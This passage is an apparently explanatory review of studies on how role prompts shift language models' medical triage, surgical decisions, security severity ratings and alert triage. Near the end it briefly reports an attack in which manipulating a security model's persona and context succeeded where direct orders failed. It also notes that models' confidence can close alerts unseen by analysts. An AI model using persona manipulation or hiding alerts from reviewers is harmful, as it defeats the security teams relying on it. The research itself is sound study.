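Abdullahi and colleagues ran the most direct test of a role's effect on triage. Their main cases came from 1,466 real emergency patients seen between 2013 and 2020 with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke). They added 201 cases with less urgent symptoms, which would normally call for routine care. The model read each case and replied with A for staying at home, B for routine care or C for emergency care.

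All five models specialise in medicine. Four belong to the HuatuoGPT-o1 family, which reasons in writing before answering. They have 7, 8, 70 and 72 billion parameters and build on the general models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The fifth, MedGemma-27B, does not write out its reasoning. The four one-sentence roles were an emergency physician, an emergency nurse, and "bold" and "cautious" versions of the physician. The baselines were "Helpful Assistant" and no persona.

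| Effect of the emergency roles | Suspected strokes | Routine cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Up to about 20 points higher | About 10 points lower |
| Expected calibration error | Up to about 20 points lower (better) | Higher (worse) |

The emergency roles also made the models recommend emergency care more often. Across all cases, the largest increase was 21 percentage points, in HuatuoGPT-7B. In suspected stroke cases, the roles outperformed both "Helpful Assistant" and the unmodified prompt, so merely adding a sentence that begins "You are a" does not explain the gain.

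Abdullahi and colleagues write that the opposing effects cancel when all cases are combined, leaving a modest improvement. But the suspected strokes outnumber the routine cases by seven to one, so a gain of 20 points in the larger group and a loss of 10 in the smaller would average to a gain of about 16. A modest improvement therefore implies that either the typical gain was well below 20 points or the average gave both groups equal weight.

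### Does the role push every case towards urgency?

The simplest explanation for these results is that an emergency role makes the model more likely to call any case an emergency. That would improve its triage in a group made up mostly of emergencies, even if it became no better at telling emergencies from other cases, and worsen its triage in any other group.

Suppose the role moves a share $m$ of the cases in a group from a lower label to "emergency". Let $f$ be the share of the moved cases that do need emergency care, and $g$ the share that had the right label before the move. Then

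$$\text{change in accuracy}=m\,(f-g)$$

If every suspected stroke needs emergency care, $f$ is 1 and $g$ is 0 in that group, so a 21-point rise in urgent labels would raise accuracy by 21 points. Among routine cases $f$ is close to zero, so the same rise would lower accuracy by about 10 points if roughly half of the moved cases had been correct before. Effects of the size that Abdullahi and colleagues report could therefore occur without any improvement in medical judgment. This is only a plausibility check, because the 21-point figure comes from one model and combines both groups.

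A rule that sends everybody to the emergency department would also score well. If all the suspected strokes and none of the other cases needed emergency care, the rule would be right for 100% of the suspected strokes and 88% of the combined set. The share of true emergencies varies a lot between tests. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, for example, 25 of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so the same rule would be right only half the time.

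An invented example with 100 emergencies and 100 routine cases shows why researchers need both kinds of case:

| Condition | Emergencies sent to hospital | Routine cases sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 70 | 20 |
| Role that lowers the threshold | 90 | 40 |
| Role that improves judgment | 90 | 10 |

A test with only emergencies would not distinguish the two roles, because accuracy would rise by 20 points under both. On routine cases, accuracy falls by 20 points under the first role and rises by 10 under the second. In the real data, accuracy on routine cases fell, which is evidence against the idea that an emergency role generally improves a model's judgment. Urgent labels also became more common, and the ratio of over-triage to under-triage rose, by as much as 0.76 in HuatuoGPT-70B. Both changes are consistent with a push towards urgency.

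The data do not establish that the push was uniform. That would require knowing how often the model sent true emergencies to hospital in each role and how often it sent everyone else, but the study gives the ratio of the two errors instead. A role could also push the model's answers and improve its judgment at the same time. The two groups of cases differ in more than urgency, since one consists of hospital intake records about a single condition and the other of symptom descriptions from a separate study. For some of the smaller models, agreement between the label they wrote and the label their token probabilities favoured also fell by about 20 points on the routine cases, so part of the loss on those cases may be disruption and not a change in urgency.

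Even a uniform shift toward more urgent care could come from a lower threshold for recommending it or from a higher estimate of the danger, if the model treats the role as evidence that its patients are sicker. Researchers cannot tell these apart when the model answers with only one letter.

Prompts that assign no role can also change how urgent a model's advice is. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* compared a default prompt with two that described how experienced people reason. Over-triage made up 88% of errors. The models recognised 13.4% of self-care cases with the default prompt and 29.8% with a prompt based on recognising familiar patterns. Accuracy on the two emergency cases went from 100% to 98%, a difference that could be chance. So when a role changes the urgency of a model's advice, the way of reasoning it suggests could matter as much as the profession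 it names.

### When lower accuracy can still mean better advice

The threshold also shows why a loss of accuracy in routine cases need not be a reason to drop the role. Take a clinic where a share $\pi$ of patients are emergencies. Suppose an emergency role catches an extra 20% of the emergencies and sends an extra 10% of the other patients to hospital needlessly. Accuracy improves overall if $0.2\pi>0.1(1-\pi)$, which means that more than a third of patients must be emergencies. If a missed emergency costs 19 times as much as a needless referral, the condition for a lower total cost is

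$$19\times0.2\,\pi>0.1\,(1-\pi)$$

This holds whenever emergencies make up more than 2.6% of patients. In a clinic where 10% of patients are emergencies, the role would improve the model's advice even though it would lower its accuracy. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the role would make the advice worse too. The calculation assumes that all the lost accuracy comes from needless emergency referrals, which the study does not show.

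### Bold and cautious physicians

The cautious physician role did not always recommend emergency care more often than the bold one, although one might expect it to if roles worked by moving the threshold. HuatuoGPT-72B recommended emergency care in 72% of cases as the cautious physician and 69% as the bold one, while MedGemma-27B did so in 85% and 87%. In these two models and in HuatuoGPT-7B, both roles recommended emergency care more often than the plain physician role did, by at most 4 percentage points.

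The balance between over-triage and under-triage was just as inconsistent. The cautious role raised HuatuoGPT-72B's ratio of over-triage to under-triage from 0.01 to 0.14, which is still only one over-triaged case for every seven under-triaged. In MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-8B, the bold version had the higher ratio. These ratios depend on the mix of cases, because a set dominated by suspected strokes offers few opportunities for over-triage.

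"Cautious" and "bold" may be too vague to set a threshold. A physician can be cautious about missing a stroke or about sending a patient to a crowded hospital unnecessarily, and the two call for opposite advice. A developer who wants fewer missed strokes would do better to tell the model which mistake is worse, and by how much, than to describe a temperament.

### How much the calibration result adds

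The improvement in calibration may largely reflect the improvement in accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30. If a role raises its accuracy to 80% without changing its confidence, the ECE falls to 0.10. By the same arithmetic, if accuracy on routine cases fell by 10 points, the ECE would worsen by 10 points. Abdullahi and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, though the study does not separate the change in confidence from the change in accuracy.

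The researchers read confidence from the labels' token probabilities, so the calibration result concerns the model's confidence in its chosen label, not a stated probability that the patient has had a stroke. A user who saw only the letter C would see neither number. The statistical tests they describe cover accuracy, consistency and the judges' rankings, but not ECE. The ECE estimate is also less certain for routine cases than for suspected strokes, because there were only 201 routine cases.

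The study also didn't test a primary-care physician role, a gap listed in its limitations section. Both medical professions it tested belong to the emergency department, so we can't tell whether the extra urgency comes from the emergency setting or would appear with any medical role. The emergency setting would be a much stronger explanation if a family doctor role made the models send fewer patients to hospital, improving their answers on routine cases and worsening them on suspected strokes.

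The results may not carry over to newer general models. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and four open models on a five-level urgency scale, without varying the role. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On complete hospital records, Claude scored 0.701 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.592. On 50 simulated nurse-patient conversations, where the model could choose when to commit to a level, Claude scored 0.215 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.280. Three clinicians each scored at least 0.887 on the same conversations.

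All six models clustered their answers at the second and third levels of urgency. If a role affects such models, much of the effect may be shifts between neighbouring levels, which a test that offers only home, routine care or emergency care could miss. Those shifts would still matter, because a small change in the middle of the scale can greatly change how long a patient waits.

### Why clinicians' preferences don't measure calibration

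Abdullahi and colleagues also tested the roles on 466 questions from a public safety test, covering harmful advice, overconfident diagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and bias. They added to each question that the user had no access to proper medical care and that a friend had said the idea was fine. The models answered in free text, and other models and clinicians compared the answers given under different roles.

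Three models (GPT-5, HuatuoGPT-70B and HuatuoGPT-72B) ranked the answers with the roles hidden. On average they ranked the medical roles above the non-medical ones for safety, helpfulness and accuracy, although they agreed poorly about individual cases. There were exceptions, such as questions about unlicensed practice, where HuatuoGPT-70B with no persona ranked above the emergency physician on both safety and helpfulness. The three models also often ranked cautious versions as safer than bold ones, even though that wording had no consistent effect on triage labels.

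Three clinicians then compared pairs of answers, one from a medical role and one from a non-medical condition, again without seeing the roles. When they were at least 50% confident in a safety judgment, they preferred the medical role's answer 77.5% of the time, and when they were at least 70% confident, 83.0% of the time. Their preference was weaker when they judged the quality of reasoning in triage cases, at 59.2% and 65.5% for the same confidence levels, and they were too unsure for the researchers to calculate agreement between them. All three clinicians co-authored the paper.

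The 77.5% is hard to interpret because the researchers chose 50 pairs on which the three judge models were unanimous, 25 favouring the medical role and 25 favouring the other. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would have preferred the medical role in half of the pairs. If the confident ratings were spread evenly over the two kinds of pair, a preference of 77.5% means that the clinicians disagreed with the judges at least 27.5% of the time. The clinicians therefore seem to have favoured the medical roles more than the judges did, but the percentage is not an estimate of how often a medical role gives the safer answer to an ordinary question.

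These preferences can't show calibration either, because the clinicians only chose which of two pieces of advice they preferred and did not compare any probabilities with outcomes. The questions were also written to provoke unsafe advice, so an answer full of warnings would usually be a good one. A model that gave the same warnings to every patient with a mild headache might do just as well in this comparison but be badly calibrated in a clinic.

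### A surgical department with four kinds of chair

*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a persona can change the recommended action without changing the main medical judgment. The researchers simulated a spine surgery department with seven language-model agents, each with its own job. The department discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. The agents that presented each case and assessed its risks did so once, and the researchers replayed their statements word for word in every condition. They changed only the prompts of the chair, which makes the decision, and the chair's deputy. Both ran on deepseek-v4-pro.

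The chair had no persona, or was consultative, autocratic or avoidant. Each version ran three times per case, which gave 60 decisions per version.

| Chair | Operate now | Do more tests first | Surgery still intended | Surgery judged to be indicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 42% | 100% | 93% |
| Consultative | 52% | 48% | 100% | 90% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 7% | 100% | 98% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 95% | 88% | 53% |

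"Surgery still intended" includes decisions to run tests expected to lead to an operation. The autocratic and avoidant personas mostly changed when the chair chose to operate. The autocratic chair ordered 0.7 tests per run and the avoidant chair 5.1, compared with 2.8 for the chair with no persona.

The pattern across cases also fits a moving threshold. The autocratic chair operated immediately in nearly every case and wavered only on three, in which the chair without a persona had never operated. The avoidant chair operated only once, in a case where the chair without a persona had operated every time. We would expect this pattern if the chairs ranked cases similarly but had different thresholds. But the avoidant persona did more than move a threshold, because the chair also judged surgery to be indicated much less often. Bai and colleagues did not ask for the probability that a patient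 would benefit or deteriorate, so their results can't show whether calibration changed.

Some of the effect comes from the model following explicit instructions. The autocratic chair's instructions were to rule quickly and reject certain objections, and the avoidant chair's were to seek further evidence and prefer not to operate. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of personas that described only character, without mentioning surgery, tests or delay. The avoidant chair, for example, was described as an anxious person who worries about blame. With these descriptions, the autocratic chair operated immediately in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%. Character alone produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant effect.

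One patient, a 75-year-old man with worsening gait, had both a compressed spinal cord and signs of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. In three runs, the chair with no persona chose surgery once, conservative care once and more tests once. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation all three times and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The man's real surgeons had done that operation first, but his walking kept getting worse, and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

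Over all 20 cases, the autocratic chair's three runs agreed 85% of the time, compared with 50% for the chair with no persona. But the autocratic chair chose to operate 93% of the time, and Bai and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce agreement in 81% of cases. A user who repeated the question might have mistaken this consistency for reliability.

The effects also appeared when the researchers ran the chair and deputy on a second model, gpt-5.6-terra, in ten of the cases. The rate of immediate surgery was 50% with no persona, 80% with the autocratic chair and zero with the avoidant one. The researchers always changed the deputy's prompt along with the chair's, so the study can't separate the effects of the two prompts. There is no correct rate of surgery to judge the chairs against, because the published treatment was only one team's choice.

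### Medical roles with smaller effects

Assigning a model a profession alone seems to change its recommendations less than describing how somebody decides. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5's treatment recommendations for 100 real cases of gastrointestinal cancer with those of the hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists. GPT-5 agreed with the board in 84% of cases as a surgical oncologist, 84% as a medical oncologist, 78% as a radiation oncologist and 83% when it simulated the whole board. The differences were not statistically significant. Nearly all the answers used the assigned specialty's vocabulary, but this had no detectable relation to agreement with the board.

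Stifini and colleagues' conclusion that the roles converged on the same decisions is stronger than their data support. They calculated that 14 of the 15 comparisons had at most a 41% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. The totals were similar across roles, but the three specialists chose the same type of treatment in only 72 of the 100 cases. Some of the disagreements in the other 28 are probably random variation, but GPT-5 answered each case only once per role, so we can't separate that variation from a role effect.

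Medical knowledge is less sensitive to the role. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and four Qwen2.5 models in seven medical roles. On questions from the US medical licensing examination, DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.9% as an emergency doctor and 89.4% as a medical student, and GPT-4o scored 78.2% and 80.2% in the same roles. These results are compatible with the triage experiment. An anatomy question has no "more urgent" answer for a model in an emergency role to choose, so the model could change its threshold for sending patients to hospital and still get the same exam score.

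Roles can also affect how much a model trusts other people, which would change its estimate of the danger as well as its threshold for acting. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave models exam questions and falsely told them that other physicians had ruled out the correct answer. They cast each model as either a "medical assistant AI" or a "medical expert AI". The proprietary models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash) resisted the false claim better in the expert role, but the role made little difference in three small open models. In triage, a model cast as an assistant might therefore defer more to a referral letter that wrongly dismisses a stroke. But the test can't show which role is better calibrated because it used only false claims, so a model could pass by ignoring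 every colleague, including those who were right.

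## What a severity rating measures, and how roles affect it in security

A security team that can't investigate everything starts with whatever looks most severe. If a model rates the accountant's suspicious login "High" instead of "Medium", somebody may look at it today instead of next week. A role could change that rating in several ways, because a severity rating combines several judgments.

### Four judgments in one word

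To grade the login, the model must judge how much harm an intruder could do with the account, how likely that harm is, who would suffer it and how much it matters. Suppose the downloaded files contain customers' home addresses. A model in the role of a finance director might base its grade mainly on the fine, while one in the role of a privacy officer might base it on the danger to a customer hiding from a violent relative. Both could give the same account of what the intruder took and the same chance of misuse, but still choose different grades because they give weight to different people. If the role changed the estimated chance of misuse instead, we could in principle check the estimate against events.

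Some scales keep these parts separate. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) rates attacks on language models with one set of factors for likelihood and another for impact. Some of these attacks are jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its safety training. Jailbreaks by people who can inspect the model's internals averaged 6.88 out of 9 for ease of exploitation and 2.00 for loss of availability, a difference that a single grade would hide.

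### What the rules of CVSS settle

Most vendors rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) calls the "de facto severity score". An assessor rates each flaw on eight metrics. Four describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, how difficult the attack is, what access rights it needs, and whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link. Three rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. The last, scope, records whether the attack affects anything outside the control of the security authority that governs the flawed component.

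A fixed formula turns these choices into a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, for a flaw that stays within its scope, the score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

$$\text{Impact}=6.42\,\bigl[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\bigr]$$

$$\text{Exploitability}=8.22\times AV\times AC\times PR\times UI$$

Each symbol is the numerical weight of one metric. The weights for confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$) and availability ($A$) are 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

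Suppose a website lets any logged-in user change another user's e-mail address. The attack works over the internet, is easy and needs no help from the victim, so exploitability is $8.22\times0.85\times0.77\times0.62\times0.85=2.84$. The rest of the score depends on what the assessor thinks the attacker gains.

| Reading of the harm | Confidentiality and integrity | Impact | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
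| The attacker sees and alters a few account details | Low | 2.51 | 5.4 | Medium |
| The attacker resets the password and takes over the account | High | 5.18 | 8.1 | High |

A role could affect the choice between low and high, though not the formula. The definitions in the CVSS specification narrow that choice. An assessor should score the damage that the evidence supports, not everything that might follow from it, and should not assume the worst case when information is missing.

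This basic score also omits two of the four judgments. It measures how easily someone could exploit a flaw, not how likely anyone is to try, and it is the same for a hospital as for a hobbyist running the same software. Other scores are meant to fill these gaps, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

### Agreement with a reference is not calibration

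We can check the calibration of that 30-day probability by waiting a month and counting the outcomes. A grade such as "High" has no outcome to count unless its definition specifies one. A company could, for example, define "Critical" as a flaw with at least an even chance of causing a million-dollar loss within a year if nobody fixes it. Without such a definition, a severity rating has no calibration in the strict sense, and researchers can only measure how well it agrees with a reference.

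Agreement can still show whether a role makes a model harsher or more lenient than the reference, and by how much. The direction of the errors matters because two roles could each match the reference on half of the cases, while one overrates the remaining cases and the other underrates them.

Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, measured how often models matched reference severity ratings and whether they erred high or low. They used 240 reports of software flaws from Huntr, a platform that pays outsiders to find them, with CVSS ratings agreed between the vendor and the person who reported the flaw. The eight models were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama 3.1 models and three small open models. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right level for 49.6% of reports, while always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.2%. All 30 combinations overrated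 at least 45% of the reports, and one overrated 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports. To give a low rating, a model has to conclude that there is no plausible route to serious damage, and a single such route is enough for a high one.

Feng and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on four reports and found three recurring mistakes. The models counted damage that a report only speculated about, treated severe damage as a change of scope, and assumed the worst case when information was missing. In one report, an attacker could overwrite files but not read them, yet every model that gave a usable rating graded the loss of confidentiality as high.

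A role could plausibly encourage the same mistakes. A model told to think like an attacker might build longer chains of speculative damage, and one told to be a cautious analyst might assume the worst about more missing details. This study's prompts addressed the model as a "computer security expert", but it didn't test prompts without that phrase, so we don't know whether the role contributed to the overrating.

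Newer models can make the first mistake too. Feng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a report about a missing password check on e-mail address changes. The model inferred an account takeover that the reporter never claimed and scored the flaw 6.1. After another model rewrote the report to separate claims from observed effects, Opus 5.5 scored the flaw 4.2.

The published ratings of that flaw are even further apart. Huntr lists it at 8.1 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 3.5, so a model's score could move from one to the other when its role changed and match a recognised source both times. The two sources gave different scores to three of the four reports, and in two cases the difference changed the severity level. A researcher who compares roles against only one of these sources may mistake an ordinary disagreement between assessors for an error by the model.

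### No clean test of a role in security

No published experiment seems to have changed only a model's role and recorded its CVSS scores, alert verdicts or hazard grades. Several security studies assign the model a role, but they all either change something else as well or lack the measurement we need.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares a bare request to review code with a longer prompt that begins by calling the model "a world-class security researcher" who thinks like an attacker. The longer prompt adds a severity rubric, a table of about 27 kinds of vulnerability and advice on avoiding false alarms, so a difference in results could come from the role or from any of these additions. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023), a "security expert" prompt did relatively well across models including GPT-4, but it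 also included a step-by-step procedure for finding flaws.

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) tests how faithfully a security model plays its persona and gives it 4.95 out of 5 for consistency. That score doesn't measure whether the model's verdicts change with the persona. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compares different models' verdicts on 135 alerts and reports that GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms, but it doesn't compare roles.

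The closest evidence comes from studies of other tasks. Each study concerns a different part of a severity judgment: who bears the harm, how much the harm matters, or which facts the grader considers.

### Who bears the harm

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, asked whether a language model identifies different risks for different stakeholders. For three AI systems, used in medical diagnosis, driving and fraud detection, they had GPT-4o list up to nine groups that use each system or are affected by it. They wrote each group into the system's description, as in "surgeons using AI medical diagnosis assistant". A tool built on language models then chose the relevant risks from a standard list. The researchers called a risk a conflict if the tool assigned it to at least one stakeholder but not all.

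| System | Risks considered | Conflicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 30 | 20 | about 66% |
| Self-driving vehicle | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| Medical diagnosis | 47 | 10 | 21% |

Some of these conflicts are probably correct, since a patient and a hospital administrator face different risks. The study made the stakeholder part of the case instead of a role assigned to the model, so it changed information that a controlled test of a role would keep fixed.

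The rule for counting conflicts also makes them easy to produce. Yadav and colleagues paraphrased each description in six ways and kept a risk only if it appeared for every paraphrase that had produced any risks. Suppose all nine stakeholders face a risk and the tool finds it in 99% of paraphrases, independently. The risk would be kept for all nine with probability $0.99^{54}$, or 58%. In nearly all the remaining 42% of cases, it would count as a conflict even though the stakeholders' true risks were identical. Real paraphrases are not independent, so the actual noise may be smaller, but the conflict rates don't measure how much the stakeholder mattered. The labels were also only "risk" or "not a risk", so they didn't grade severity.

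### How much the harm matters

A role can also change the weight a model gives to harm. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) told 15 models to play 100 personas and answer the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard psychological test. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models rated how relevant some considerations are to right and wrong, and how much they agreed with some moral statements. Each model answered every item ten times per persona.

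Repeating the questions made it possible to separate random variation from the effect of the persona. For persona $p$ and question $q$, let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average of the ten ratings and $\sigma_{pq}$ their standard deviation. The variation within personas is the average of $\sigma_{pq}$ over all $P$ personas and $Q$ questions. The variation between personas, $S$, measures how far the persona averages spread around their overall mean $\bar\mu_q$ on each question, averaged over the questions:

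$$\bar\sigma=\frac{1}{PQ}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq},\qquad S=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_q\sqrt{\frac{1}{P}\sum_p(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2}$$

Costa and colleagues report $1/\bar\sigma$ as "moral robustness" and $S$ as "moral susceptibility". Converting robustness back to $\bar\sigma$ expresses both kinds of variation in points on the rating scale.

| Model | Variation within a persona | Variation between personas |
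|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

In all 15 models, answers varied more than twice as much between personas as within a single persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost the same answer each time it was assigned the same persona, but its answers differed between personas about as much as Grok 4's did. A developer who tests a prompt by repeating it would therefore find Claude very stable, but would not learn how its answers change with a different role.

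One of the questionnaire's five scales concerns harm and care. The models' average score on it was 4.11 with no persona and 2.91 with a persona that Costa and colleagues chose because it lowered most of the scales. With two other personas, chosen for large shifts on other scales, the averages were 4.20 and 4.12. These personas were characters with their own values, not job titles, and the scores don't measure calibration because moral questions have no agreed answers. But the results make it plausible that a role could change a severity grade without changing any estimate of what will happen.

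SecurityBrief's *TELUS Digital warns persona prompts sway AI moral judgements* (2026) reported that larger models shift more between personas. The current version of the paper found only a weak trend in that direction, which could easily be chance ($p=0.15$).

### Which facts reach the grader

A model that writes a summary for another model or a person can influence the severity grade by leaving out facts. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, both with no role and in courtroom roles such as judge, prosecutor and defence attorney. Other models then listed the facts in each decision and checked which ones each summary included.

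Summaries written for attorneys with a client included fewer of the facts than summaries written for a judge or with no role. Length doesn't explain the difference, because o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words and its summaries with no role averaged 337. Three annotators with Swiss legal training rated summaries of ten cases and saw the same pattern. They judged all of o1's defence summaries to favour the defence, compared with less than 20% of its prosecutor summaries.

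The evidence that attorneys' summaries selected favourable facts is weaker. Cho and colleagues measured the share of facts favourable to the defence that a summary included, then subtracted the share of unfavourable facts it included. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, summaries with no role favoured the defence most, with a difference of 0.047, compared with 0.012 for defence attorneys and 0.001 for prosecutors. All these differences are small compared with their variation across combinations of models.

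The prompts changed the task as well as the role. The judge had to be impartial and summarise the facts first, while the defence attorney had to begin with arguments for the client and refute counterarguments. Those instructions would naturally lead to fewer facts, so we can't tell what "You are a defence attorney" would have done alone. Similarly, if a security team gave a model the role of defending the company, its incident summary might omit the detail that would have made the incident "Critical".

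### When six points of confidence close an alert

Even a small role effect can matter if a program acts on the model's output. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated company with 26 types of attack and put a language model at the end of its alarm system. The model gave a verdict and a confidence score for each alert. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closed the alert, so no analyst would see it.

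The prompt assigned no persona, but one could change which alerts analysts see. If the model calls an alert benign with 0.66 confidence, the alert goes to an analyst. If a role raises that confidence to 0.72 without adding evidence, no analyst sees the alert. A much larger shift, from 0.72 to 0.98, would change nothing under this rule. The average change in confidence is therefore a poor guide to a role's practical effect, which depends on how many alerts cross the 0.7 threshold.

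A closing threshold of 0.7 is also low for security. If the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated, three in ten alerts closed at a confidence of exactly 0.7 would be attacks. The threshold formula from the triage example justifies closing them only if a missed attack is less than about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary review. At a threshold of 0.9, that limit rises to 9 times.

The models were not well calibrated. The two commercial models' stated confidence had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18, and always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25. In one two-day simulation, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, and Gemini 4 did so for 12, though both also removed about 90% of the false alarms.

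Canale then tried a stricter rule that let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the earlier stages had scored the alert's risk below 0.9. Flash-lite missed 11 attacks instead of 17, but raised 4.6 more false alarms a day. A stricter threshold helps only if confidence varies, though. A small Qwen3 model that Canale had trained for the task reported a confidence of 0.9 for every alert, so the confidence requirement never stopped it from closing one.

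Giving the model less to decide is a better protection. In Canale's final design, fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Of 127 detected attacks in three simulations, 102 reached an analyst regardless of the model's output, so a role effect could have hidden at most the other 25. Gemini 4 hid none of those, though it hid 4 of 23 in three later simulations.

An attacker may also be able to change the role the developer assigned. Canale cites work by Pandey and Bhujang, who attacked a security team's language model and found that direct orders failed but manipulating its persona and context worked.

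### An investigator, a reviewer and a judge

Some systems use several roles on purpose. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, split alert triage between three roles, all played by the same model. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles alerts.)

| Role | Identity in the prompt | What it receives | What it does |
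|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Expert security analyst | The alert and search results | Gathers evidence and proposes a verdict |
| Adversary | Senior analyst doing quality assurance | The proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning | Challenges unsupported claims and points out missing evidence |
| Judge | Final decision-maker | The evidence, the proposal and the challenge | Decides, or asks for another round of investigation |

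In one case, an employee's account logged in to its e-mail seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist called this an attack with 0.95 confidence. The Adversary objected that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and the Judge correctly dismissed the alert with 0.90 confidence. The same model thus gave high confidence to opposite verdicts on the same log entries, although the Judge had also read the objection.

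On 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks, the full system running on GPT-4.1 missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, while the best of five simpler methods missed 40.4%. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals, and all 31 were false alarms.

Tsegai and colleagues removed the roles one at a time to see what each contributed, using a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attack alerts. When the Adversary made the final decision instead of the Judge, false alarms rose from one to nine and attack alerts caught rose from 50 to 51. This fits the idea that a model whose job is to find problems will escalate more. But the Adversary and the Judge had different instructions and saw different material, so the experiment tests the division of labour rather than the effect of a role's name.

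Separate contexts may matter more than the names of the roles. When GPT-4.1 used one of the simpler methods and reviewed its own investigation in the same conversation, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The prompts for the Strategist and the Judge also stated that missing an attack is substantially worse than raising a false alarm, so the model didn't have to infer this from either role's title. The Adversary's prompt didn't compare the two mistakes, but it set a high standard for dismissing an alert.

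## Attitude to risk and estimate of risk in financial advice

Two investors can agree on how likely a fund is to lose money and still disagree about buying it because one of them minds losses more. They differ in risk attitude, which is the willingness to accept a possible loss for a possible gain. A risk estimate is a belief about how likely the loss is and, unlike an attitude, can be factually wrong. When a persona makes a model buy more shares, either its risk attitude or its risk estimate may have changed.

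### One fund and two investors

Suppose an investor has $10,000. A savings account will turn it into $10,200 in a year, while a fund will turn it into either $14,400 or $6,400, with equal probability. In expected utility theory, the investor assigns a utility $u(x)$ to each outcome $x$, weights it by its probability $p$, and picks the option with the larger total:

$$U=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

A risk-neutral investor values every extra dollar equally, so their utility is $u(x)=x$. For a cautious investor we can use $u(x)=\sqrt{x}$. Each extra dollar then adds less utility than the one before, so losing a given amount lowers utility more than gaining the same amount raises it.

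| Investor | Believed chance of a loss | Utility of the fund | Utility of the account | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 10,400 | 10,200 | Fund |
| Cautious | 50% | 100.0 | 101.0 | Account |
| Neutral but pessimistic | 60% | 9,600 | 10,200 | Account |

The cautious and the pessimistic investor both choose the account, so an observer can't tell from their choices that only the pessimist has the odds wrong. The neutral investor would switch to the account if the chance of a loss rose above 52.5%, and the cautious investor switches at about 47.5%, so a risk attitude works like the decision thresholds in triage. To separate attitude from estimate, an experimenter must state the odds or ask the model for them.

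### Answering a questionnaire in character

Financial advisers often measure a client's attitude to risk with a questionnaire. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) gave the broker Charles Schwab's questionnaire to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, 100 times per persona. Each persona was a single opening line, such as "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual." Two of the seven questions concern how long the client will invest, and the other five produce a risk tolerance score.

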